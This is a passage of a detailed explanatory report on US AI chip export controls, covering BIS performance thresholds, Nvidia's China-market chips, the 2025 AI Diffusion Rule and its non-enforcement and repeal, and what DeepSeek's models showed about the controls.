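# The loosening of US AI chip export controls in 2025, and what it shows about how long technical limits on AI last

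## How do US chip export controls work, and where did the line stand in January 2025?

An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission to send a product or technology abroad. Since 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the chips that companies use for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to keep the most powerful ones out of China. These chips are data center processors, which perform enormous numbers of simple multiplications at the same time. Developers use thousands of them together for training, which is building an AI model from data, and more of them for inference, which is running the finished model to produce answers. The computing power available for either job is called compute. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips in this market, so the history of the controls largely concerns its products.

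The government gave a military reason for the controls. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first published rule on AI chips, officials listed what they believed China was doing with advanced chips and supercomputers: designing and testing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speeding up military decisions and logistics, running autonomous military systems, and monitoring its own citizens. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials put more weight on AI itself. They worried that the largest AI models could help China design weapons and plan operations, and so surpass the United States and its allies militarily.

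Neither rule aimed to cut China off from AI chips in general. Officials described their approach as calibrated, and wrote that they had tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade. Both rules used numerical thresholds to separate chips that were ordinary commerce from those that were a military concern. A legal limit like this, based on a measurable property of the product, is a technical limit.

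### Who writes the rules, and who can change them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip rules. Its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of that year's defense bill. The act lets BIS keep a list of controlled items and require sellers to get a license from the bureau. Whether a sale needs a license depends on the item, the destination and sometimes the buyer.

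The license requirement also applies outside the United States. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, but under the foreign direct product rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips whose makers relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. Since November 17, 2023, the requirement has also applied to companies headquartered in China or another country in Country Group D:5 (the US list of arms-embargoed countries), wherever they operate (BIS, 2026).

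Whether BIS approves an export license application depends on the review standard. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a special reason to approve, while under case-by-case review it weighs each application on its facts. Under the 2022 rule, applications to send advanced chips to China faced a presumption of denial. BIS used case-by-case review for companies sending chip-making equipment to factories in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or a friendly country, and it would consider the level of the technology, the customers and the compliance plans.

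The license review standard has an effect before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reads any application, because companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides a rough official measure of this. The rule, which took effect on the day it was published, moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review but left the license requirement unchanged. Officials estimated that this change alone would bring in 100 more applications a year.

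It could do so because of an unusual exemption. Most federal agencies must publish a draft regulation and collect comments before it takes effect, and people it harms can then challenge it in court under the Administrative Procedure Act. The U.S. Code exempts export control decisions from both the comment process and these court challenges, with narrow exceptions. The president must still notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the export regulations and explain it, but does not need their approval. Unless Congress passes a new law, the executive can tighten a chip rule, loosen it, or replace one review standard with another on its own.

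The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually asks for comments after a rule is already in force. It released the 2022 rule on October 7, and some parts took effect that day. The public had until December 12 to comment, a deadline that BIS later extended. BIS responded a year later, in the 2023 rule, to 43 submissions on 78 topics. One commenter complained that BIS had not seemed ready to advise the public on its own rule. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chip-making equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. That is a good argument for acting quickly when the government tightens controls, but it doesn't apply when the government loosens them, because nobody needs to stockpile before a rule that makes buying easier. Yet the exemption covers both cases equally.

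BIS can act even faster with an is-informed letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a license requirement only on the company that receives it, without a published rule. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, a senior BIS official tells the company that there is an unacceptable risk of diversion (when legally sold chips are moved to a buyer or country not allowed to receive them) or of other conduct against US interests.

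Controls on AI chips began this way, about six weeks before the first published rule. On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell A100 and H100 chips to China, Hong Kong and Russia. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that equaled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. According to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*, the official reason was the risk of a "military end use", and Nvidia had $400 million of orders at stake that quarter. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) wrote that BIS rarely used such letters. Miller & Chevalier later described their use as increasing. Nvidia (2025) reported to its investors that the government used a direct notice again in April 2025, for the H20.

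The public knows about these notices largely because Nvidia, as a listed company, has to disclose them. Congress may not be much better informed, since the duty to notify the two committees covers only amendments to the regulations, and on a plain reading a letter to one company is not an amendment.

### How BIS measures a chip

The main number in the chip rules is total processing performance, or TPP. In the 2023 rule the formula is:

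TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), a step that AI models repeat many times. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each of these as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the operations-per-second figure on the chip's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers is less precise but faster than on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying by the bit length makes the two comparable. BIS gives the example of a chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 300 trillion 16-bit operations. Its TPP is 4,800 in both cases.

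BIS standardizes the calculation so that sellers can't choose the figure that suits them. It adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip, uses the bit length that gives the highest result, and ignores shortcuts that work only when the data contain many zeros.

The H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H200 has the same processor with better memory, so its TPP is the same. The H20, a weakened chip of the same generation (which Nvidia calls Hopper), does about 296 trillion, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, or 15% of the H100's.

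The second number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. BIS counts only the area built with three-dimensional transistors, which for these chips is the whole processor. The Hopper processor in both the H100 and the H20 measures about 814 square millimeters, so the H100 has a density of 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4, and the H20 has a density of 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

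BIS added a density limit in 2023 because sellers could get around a limit on TPP alone by splitting a chip into smaller ones. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimeters, for example, has a density of 6. A seller could split it into three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each, far below a 4,800 line, and a customer could buy three times as many. But each small chip would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be 6, and a density limit just below that would cover all three. The seller could still spread the same performance over much more silicon, which costs money, or make chips with a TPP just under 1,600, where the density test no longer applies. A buyer would need ten of those to equal one H100.

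For data center chips going to China, the thresholds of the 2023 rule work out like this:

| TPP | Performance density | What the seller needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | license, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | license, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |
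| anything lower | | neither |

The notice procedure is a middle tier. The seller notifies BIS before the first shipment, and BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead without a license.

### What Nvidia built to fit under each line

The earlier test, from 2022, required a license for China if a chip had a TPP of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. (The rule did not yet use the name TPP, but the calculation was the same.) Both thresholds were close to the specifications of Nvidia's A100, which has a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed was a sensible criterion because training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But a chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering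 either number.

Nvidia lowered the link speed, producing the A800 in place of the A100 and the H800 in place of the H100. The H800 kept the H100's full TPP of 15,832, more than three times the supposed limit. Only its link speed was lower, at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

The best account of why this surprised officials is in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, based on conversations with people in government and industry. Officials had assumed that Chinese customers would have to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would take years to develop a new chip for China. They did not know that Nvidia builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips, which let it switch off a faulty part and still sell the rest. Nvidia made finished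 A100s legal to sell to China by blowing fuses to slow their links. The H800 needed only a little re-engineering.

According to the same report, the government knew by December 2022 that the rule was not working but did not fix it until October 2023. Over roughly that year, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, including some chips of little use for AI. CSIS also cites reporting that hardly anyone tried to smuggle large numbers of the banned chips into China in this period, which makes sense when the legal ones were nearly as good. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that chips below the old limit offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The 2022 limit stayed in force for a year without being loosened, and nobody pressed to loosen it, but it did little of what its designers intended.

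In the 2023 rule, BIS stopped using link speed to decide which chips needed a license and relied on TPP and performance density. This put the A800 and H800 under the license requirement along with the originals. Nvidia (2023) listed them all in a filing, together with the RTX 4090, a gaming card that exceeds the TPP threshold. Chips not meant for data centers could still go to China under the notice procedure. BIS also extended the license requirement to more countries. The expanded requirement covered 43 countries, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, and Nvidia's filing names Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam among them. BIS adopted a presumption of approval for most sales to countries outside the arms-embargoed group, because its concern there was diversion to China.

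The rule was due to take effect on November 17, 2023, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately to its data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* quoted a filing in which Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, wrote that the company expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was so strong.

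Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, just below the 300 trillion that would have brought its TPP to 2,400 and triggered the notice procedure. It also has to pass the density test. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 stays below a density of 3.2 only if its area is more than 740 square millimeters, and the large Hopper processor is comfortably bigger than that. The H20 therefore needed neither a license nor a notice.

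These are the commonly quoted peak figures for the server versions of the four chips. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 900 |
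| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 | 900 |

The H20's link speed is back at the H100's level because BIS had stopped counting it. Its memory bandwidth is higher than the H100's because BIS had never limited memory bandwidth; the 2022 test of link speed expressly excluded traffic between a chip and its working memory. This bandwidth matters a good deal for inference because, to produce each new word or fragment of a word, a chip has to read much of the model from memory, which for large models often takes longer than the arithmetic. An H20 can match or beat an H100 at this reading, but it is far weaker for training, where raw arithmetic matters much more.

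Whether the H20 was a loophole depends on which BIS document one starts from. In 2023 BIS wrote that it was revising the thresholds to control chips for AI training, and by that account the rule was meant to allow products roughly like the H20. But most of the dangers BIS had described in 2022, such as faster military decisions and the mass surveillance of citizens, come from running finished models. A government worried about those dangers would also want to limit memory bandwidth. BIS eventually did so for sales to China in its January 2026 rule on the H200, which limits TPP to 21,000 and memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes a second.

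Another gap in the controls was remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data center over a network, without importing them. In the 2023 rule, BIS cited reports of Chinese companies working in data centers outside China that held restricted chips. It required licenses for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but it only asked for comments on companies that rent out computing power.

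The 2023 thresholds were still in place at the start of January 2025. A Chinese internet company that wanted H100s or H200s needed a license that BIS would presumably refuse. The same company could order thousands of H20s without Nvidia having to notify anyone, unless BIS had restricted the company by name or for military ties.

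## What would the AI Diffusion Rule have done, and why was it dropped?

The AI Diffusion Rule was the Biden administration's last and broadest export control on AI chips. BIS released it on January 13, 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office. At the time, a seller needed a license to export a chip like the H100 only if the buyer was in one of about 40 countries or had its headquarters in a country under an arms embargo. A company in Switzerland, India or Malaysia could buy any number without a license. The new rule would have required a license for every sale abroad, with exceptions for buyers BIS trusted.

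BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that stronger AI models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The press release, BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), quoted National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on two further aims. These were to keep the data centers that train the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries, and to counter circumvention, which in practice mostly meant diverting chips to China through third countries.

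### Three groups of countries

The license requirement covered the same data center chips that already needed a license for China. The H20 was not one of them, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) notes that H20s did not count toward the new limits.

The first group consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation, lists them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Buyers both located and headquartered in the group were exempt in practice, but an Emirati company's Paris office did not qualify. Each buyer signed one certificate promising not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the largest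 models. The seller had to file that certificate with BIS only for buyers receiving 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

At the other end, the rule changed nothing for Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5. They and their companies still faced a presumption of denial, whatever the quantity.

Every other country was in the middle group, and each, including India and Estonia, got the same initial cap: a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. BIS would review applications under a presumption of approval until licensed sales to a country reached its cap, and then refuse the rest. Chips imported before 2025 did not count. A government could raise its cap by up to 100%, to about 99,800 H100s, by giving the US government assurances about how it would control the chips.

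### The routes outside the cap

Each buyer in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and these orders did not count toward its country's cap. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to send BIS a copy. BIS counted all the subsidiaries of one parent company as a single buyer.

The rule offered two kinds of advance authorization for large data centers. Companies headquartered in the first group of countries could apply for the universal kind, which would let them build almost anywhere without asking again. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled computing power inside the first group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

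An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 of them at home and another 250,000 at home or in allied countries. It could have spread the remaining 250,000 over the middle group, with up to 70,000 in one country. That is more than the country's own cap of 49,900, and BIS confirmed in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the company's allowance and the country's cap did not count against each other. Four such companies could have put 280,000 H100s in Malaysia. So the cap limited how much compute in a middle-group country could belong to anyone other than approved companies, most of which would have been American, but it did not really limit how much the country could host.

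The second kind, a national authorization, was open to companies from the middle group too, and covered one country at a time. Its limits rose every quarter and were also separate from the country cap.

| Route for the middle group | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap after government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
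| National authorization, per company per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Both authorizations had many security conditions. Data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and pass an outside audit every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Companies had to show that they no longer depended on Chinese AI chips or advanced networking equipment, and report their chip holdings twice a year. Applicants for a national authorization also had to explain how they would verify that chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers.

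### The control on model weights

The rule also contained the first US export control on AI models themselves. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. BIS required a license to send abroad the weights of closed models (ones whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the best-known models of early 2025 were trained with close to 10^25, about a tenth of the threshold. Companies from the first group could still move their own weights to secured data centers outside the arms-embargoed countries. License applications for users from anywhere else faced a presumption of denial. BIS also claimed authority over models that foreign developers trained abroad on controlled chips.

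The rule exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, even if training it took more than 10^26 operations. BIS had good reason for this, since there is little point in guarding a model when a better one is free. But it meant the real threshold would have risen whenever a developer anywhere, including in China, published a stronger open model, and BIS did not regulate those developers.

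The chip caps were not well matched to the weight threshold of 10^26 operations. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a country's full cap of H100s could reach the threshold in 23 days at peak speed, or in roughly two months at the efficiency developers usually get. CSIS described the goal as keeping middle-group countries at least a generation behind the leading models. If one buyer had collected a country's whole cap, the cap would not have achieved this in 2025, but it would have over time, because the allowance was fixed and the largest models kept growing.

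### The case for the rule

The AI developer Anthropic made one of the fullest public arguments for the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to BIS on April 29. Its main concern was smuggling. It argued that Chinese firms kept setting up shell companies in third countries, buying chips there legally and sending them on to China. If only exports to about 40 countries needed a license, smugglers could go through the others. Under a worldwide requirement, an official would have to review large orders before the chips shipped.

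The evidence in the submission was uneven. One example was an operation that moved 53,000 banned chips, worth $12 million, to China through a South Korean company. At about $226 each, these were not AI data center chips. Anthropic's own estimate for H100s (1,700 for about $40 million) works out at over $23,000 each. Another example, a smuggler who hid processors in a fake pregnancy bump, involved ordinary Intel desktop processors. A Singapore fraud case was much more relevant. It concerned $390 million of servers, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek.

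The second argument was about where data centers get built. Anthropic expected chips and electrical equipment to stay scarce, so each data center built in a country with cheap power and large subsidies would mean one fewer in the United States. It warned that within three to five years, America could depend on foreign data centers for its own needs. CSIS was more critical of the rule but agreed that cloud companies build where power is cheap, for commercial reasons.

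Anthropic also wanted parts of the rule to be stricter. It asked BIS to lower the small-order limit, because orders under it went through without review. Ten shell companies with no visible common owner could have collected 17,000 H100s a year, as long as each stayed under its limit and signed a false certificate. Anthropic also warned against any pause, arguing that Chinese firms were already stockpiling ahead of the May deadline and a delay would give them longer. Anthropic had less to lose than the rule's opponents, since it buys compute and does not sell chips or data center space abroad.

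### The case against

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against the rule before its release, and that Nvidia earned more abroad than at home. On the day of the release, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule "misguided" and a "sweeping overreach", and complained that officials had drafted its more than 200 pages in secret. His statement, published a week before Trump's second term began, also credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for America's strength in AI.

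Oracle objected in more detail. *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025) attacked a draft of the rule eight days before BIS released the final text. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive vice president, accepted controls on weapons design and on training the most advanced models. But he argued that most AI chips abroad run ordinary features in cloud services for banks, hospitals and shops, and that the thousands of existing data centers doing this work have no reason to meet a security standard written for US government data. He said the government could directly regulate very large training clusters, which use too much electricity to hide, and leave everyone else alone.

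This is a reasonable alternative, though it deals better with secret clusters than with chips that leave a warehouse in small lots. Glueck's point about the draft's 60-day compliance period no longer applied once the published rule gave companies 120 days. Glueck also wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80% and hand it to the Chinese. The 80% figure seems too high. CSIS cited figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the first group already had more than 75% of the world's AI data center capacity, so even a total ban on sales to everyone else could hardly have shrunk the market that much.

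The same figures weaken the complaint that the location conditions were harsh. On average, cloud companies already met the 75% and 50% requirements, though some did not. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS expected this to put the company over the 7% limit.

Malaysia had the most to lose. CSIS reported that the country's data center capacity, 100 megawatts in 2023, was on course to reach about 3,500 by 2027, with nearly half of that designed for the newest Nvidia chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the rest of the server, the chips allowed under the country cap would have filled around 70 megawatts. But Malaysia was also a good example of what worried BIS, because ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027.

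The rule also offended foreign governments. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had strongly supported American security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, were all in the capped group, along with Portugal, Greece, Israel and Switzerland. CSIS did not expect such countries to switch to Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, in the short term, because its chips were one to two generations behind. It expected them to drift away more slowly, by building modest systems of their own and relying on open models, many of them Chinese. An analysis from Brookings, another Washington think tank, also predicted that the rule would "significantly undermine" American leadership in AI. The rule would have helped a few capped countries. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia had needed a license for any advanced chip since 2023, and the rule would have given them a small-order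 exception and a clear procedure for larger purchases.

Supporters and critics largely agreed that the caps would tighten by themselves. CSIS calculated that the allowance of 50,000 H100s was worth about 22,000 of Nvidia's next-generation B200 chips, or 13,200 of the GB300s after that. The computing power is the same, but it becomes a smaller share of what a modern data center holds. CSIS counted this as a hidden cost for the capped countries, while Anthropic counted it as a benefit that would "compound with time". Which view one takes depends on whether one sees the middle group of countries mainly as customers or mainly as places from which chips leak.

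### What BIS did on May 13, 2025

BIS had delayed compliance until May 15, 2025, so that companies could study the rule and comment on it. This left the next administration, which had no stake in the rule, to decide whether to enforce it. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, May 8, 2025) described the rule as an attempt to balance control of technology, promotion of American products, and leverage for deals with individual countries.

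On May 13, two days before the deadline, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told its enforcement staff not to do so. The bureau said it would formally rescind the rule later and issue a replacement, but gave no date or details. The Commerce Department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, as quoted in the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. It also cited damage to diplomatic relations. These were the main arguments Nvidia and Oracle had made in January.

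The bureau issued three guidance documents the same day, which the law firm Akin Gump summarized in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

The guidance that drew the most attention concerned Huawei's Ascend chips. Under General Prohibition 10, an existing part of the export regulations, nobody may sell, store or use an item knowing that someone broke US export law in producing or shipping it. BIS reasoned that advanced Chinese chips were almost certainly made with American design software or factory equipment, which would put them under US jurisdiction, and that their makers had probably lacked the required licenses. It named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. A company in any country could be breaking US law by using them, unless it had bought a chip only to test or take apart.

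The department's first announcement said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Swissinfo, the department soon removed that phrase and wrote of "risks" instead. China's government protested anyway, saying the guidance undermined what the two countries had agreed in trade talks in Geneva.

The second document covered training AI models for Chinese companies. Sellers might need a license to supply a data center if they knew it would train models for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS could also blacklist a foreign company for such training even if it had broken no rule. The third document listed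 eleven warning signs of diversion and the checks that sellers should make on new customers.

The day's changes eased restrictions for some and increased legal risk for others. Sellers to Switzerland, India, Poland or Malaysia no longer faced a license requirement or a cap. The controls that predated the Diffusion Rule stayed in force, including those for China, Chinese-owned companies abroad and, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* pointed out, most of the Middle East. Users of Huawei chips and data centers with Chinese customers faced new legal risk. The law firm Steptoe concluded that there was no broad retreat from AI export controls.

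That is fair as far as China is concerned, but the two changes differed in kind. BIS dropped fixed numerical limits that companies could check against their order books, and it added warnings about how it interpreted existing law. The force of those warnings depended on what a seller knew and how often BIS would pursue a case. BIS could also revise the guidance easily, as it had shown by quickly changing the Huawei wording.

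### Gulf deals and an export program

Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement. The Decoder reported that the state-owned company Humain had just announced plans for data centers with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments presented plans for a 5-gigawatt data center campus that the Emirati company G42 would build. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, noted that several news outlets had predicted the rule's end would coincide with the trip.

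Dropping the rule removed the cap on chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. Under the rule, officials would have had to refuse further applications once a country reached its cap, even if the president wanted a deal, but now they could approve any amount. These sales still needed licenses, as they had since 2023.

The first large approvals came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorized up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain, with security and reporting conditions. Each company's allowance was more than two and a half times the old country cap. But it was close to what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a company with a national authorization, about a third above the limit for the end of 2025 and below the limit for mid-2026. The full Gulf plans, for hundreds of thousands of chips, would have far exceeded the rule's 2027 limit, equivalent to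 about 84,000 GB300s per company per country.

The other successor was a program to promote sales. In the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, an executive order of July 23, 2025, Trump told the government to help spread American AI systems abroad so that other countries would adopt American technology and standards. The government would support groups of companies offering complete packages, from chips and data centers to models and applications. The Commerce Department asked for comments by November 28 in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime*, the department planned a "menu" of packages that officials would promote to allies and partners. In the Federal Register (2026), it called for proposals from April 1 to June 30, 2026, and promised decisions within 60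 days of a complete application.

This policy kept two of the three aims that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had identified, promotion and leverage. Control over the middle group now depended on the diversion guidance and on what each government agreed to. The program set no limit on anyone, so it could not serve as the replacement rule that BIS had promised.

### Eighteen months on the books

The government did not rescind the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, although many headlines said it had. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, legally in effect since January 13, 2025, but BIS did not apply it. An American company that shipped 60,000 H100s to a Polish firm in 2026 would have violated the regulation as written, and its protection would have been an under secretary's instruction to the enforcement staff. Any later official could have withdrawn that instruction without drafting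 a new rule. On a plain reading, the decision also did not trigger the duty to notify Congress, because BIS had not amended any regulations.

This caused some confusion among companies, and BIS later had to clarify that certain older chip controls remained in effect, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Still, there is little sign that the unenforced text held anyone back, since sellers knew from the announcement that BIS would not enforce it.

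On November 16, 2026, BIS released a new rule that formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, though it mainly concerned Chinese companies' remote access to chips. It was to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, scheduled for November 19. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quoted BIS's statement in the new rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The cap of 790 million TPP stayed in the regulations for 22 months without being loosened, but it never constrained sales, so the published regulations alone make it look more durable than it was.

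Critics had disputed where the caps should be and which countries belonged in which group, but the administration never had to settle those questions, because it could choose not to enforce the rule without proposing different caps. Dropping a limit this way is probably easier before it takes effect. On May 13, BIS had no licenses to cancel under the caps, and no company had yet lost a sale because of them or organized its business around them.

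The repeal removed the country groups, the control on model weights, the small-order exception and the exemption for allies. BIS kept an exception for companies that make and store chips bound for permitted customers, and the provision that extends US jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips worldwide. BIS also abolished the data center authorization, which it had created in October 2024, before the Diffusion Rule.

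## Did DeepSeek show that the controls had failed?

On January 20, 2025, a week after BIS released the Diffusion Rule, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek published R1, an open model with results similar to those of o1, which OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a pretrained model it had released in December 2024. A pretrained model has learned mainly by predicting text. DeepSeek then added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This produces a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

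Within a week, according to CSIS, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia had lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. Many early commentators argued that demand for Nvidia's chips might collapse if a strong model needed so little computing.

DeepSeek was less of an outsider than the reaction to it suggested. It belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. By mid-2022, before the US published its first chip rule, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s and spent about $180 million on two data centers. The only other Chinese companies with that many A100s were four large technology firms.

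### What the $5.6 million paid for

In its paper on V3, DeepSeek reported 2,788,000 hours of computing on H800s, the chips whose links Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the 2022 rule. It priced each hour at $2:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

About 2,000 chips running day and night for 58 days would add up to that many hours. The $2 is an estimated rental price, so the total is roughly what a customer would have paid to rent the chips for the job. Buying 2,000 of them would have cost around $40 million, at about $20,000 each.

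DeepSeek's cost figure covers only the final, successful pretraining run. It leaves out the hundreds of earlier experiments, later fine-tuning, the computing needed to serve users, and staff. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* cited Bank of America analysts who called the number "misleading" for this reason. But CSIS pointed out that DeepSeek had stated clearly what it was counting. The mistake was to compare the cost of one run with everything American companies spent.

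Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a fairer comparison in his late January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained 9 to 12 months earlier, had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, V3's run cost a little under a fifth as much.

DeepSeek's total spending was far higher than the widely quoted cost of training its model. The research firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times the quoted cost. Amodei used the same reporting to argue that DeepSeek did not have far fewer resources than its American rivals, which he guessed had two to three times as many chips.

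The chip count overstates DeepSeek's computing power, because 30,000 of its 50,000 Hopper chips were H20s, which are weak at training. Measured by TPP, the 50,000 chips equal about 24,500 H100s. The largest AI cluster in the world in early 2025, built by Elon Musk's xAI, had 200,000 H100s, about eight times as much computing power.

### Did a strong model on weakened chips prove failure?

People who thought the controls had failed reasoned that the United States had restricted chips to hold back Chinese AI, yet DeepSeek had matched American models using chips that remained legal. They concluded either that the controls could not restrain a capable developer or that leading models did not need huge numbers of top chips. Some went further and said the controls had helped Chinese AI. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, argued that restricting chips had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese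 innovation. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, made a similar case in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* in October 2025, adding that the restrictions had also encouraged Chinese firms to make their own chips.

DeepSeek did use weakened chips, but the H800 was weaker than the H100 only in the links between chips. Several of DeepSeek's innovations are methods for getting around slow links, which is good evidence that it trained V3 on H800s. DeepSeek had therefore worked around the one weakness that the 2022 rule imposed.

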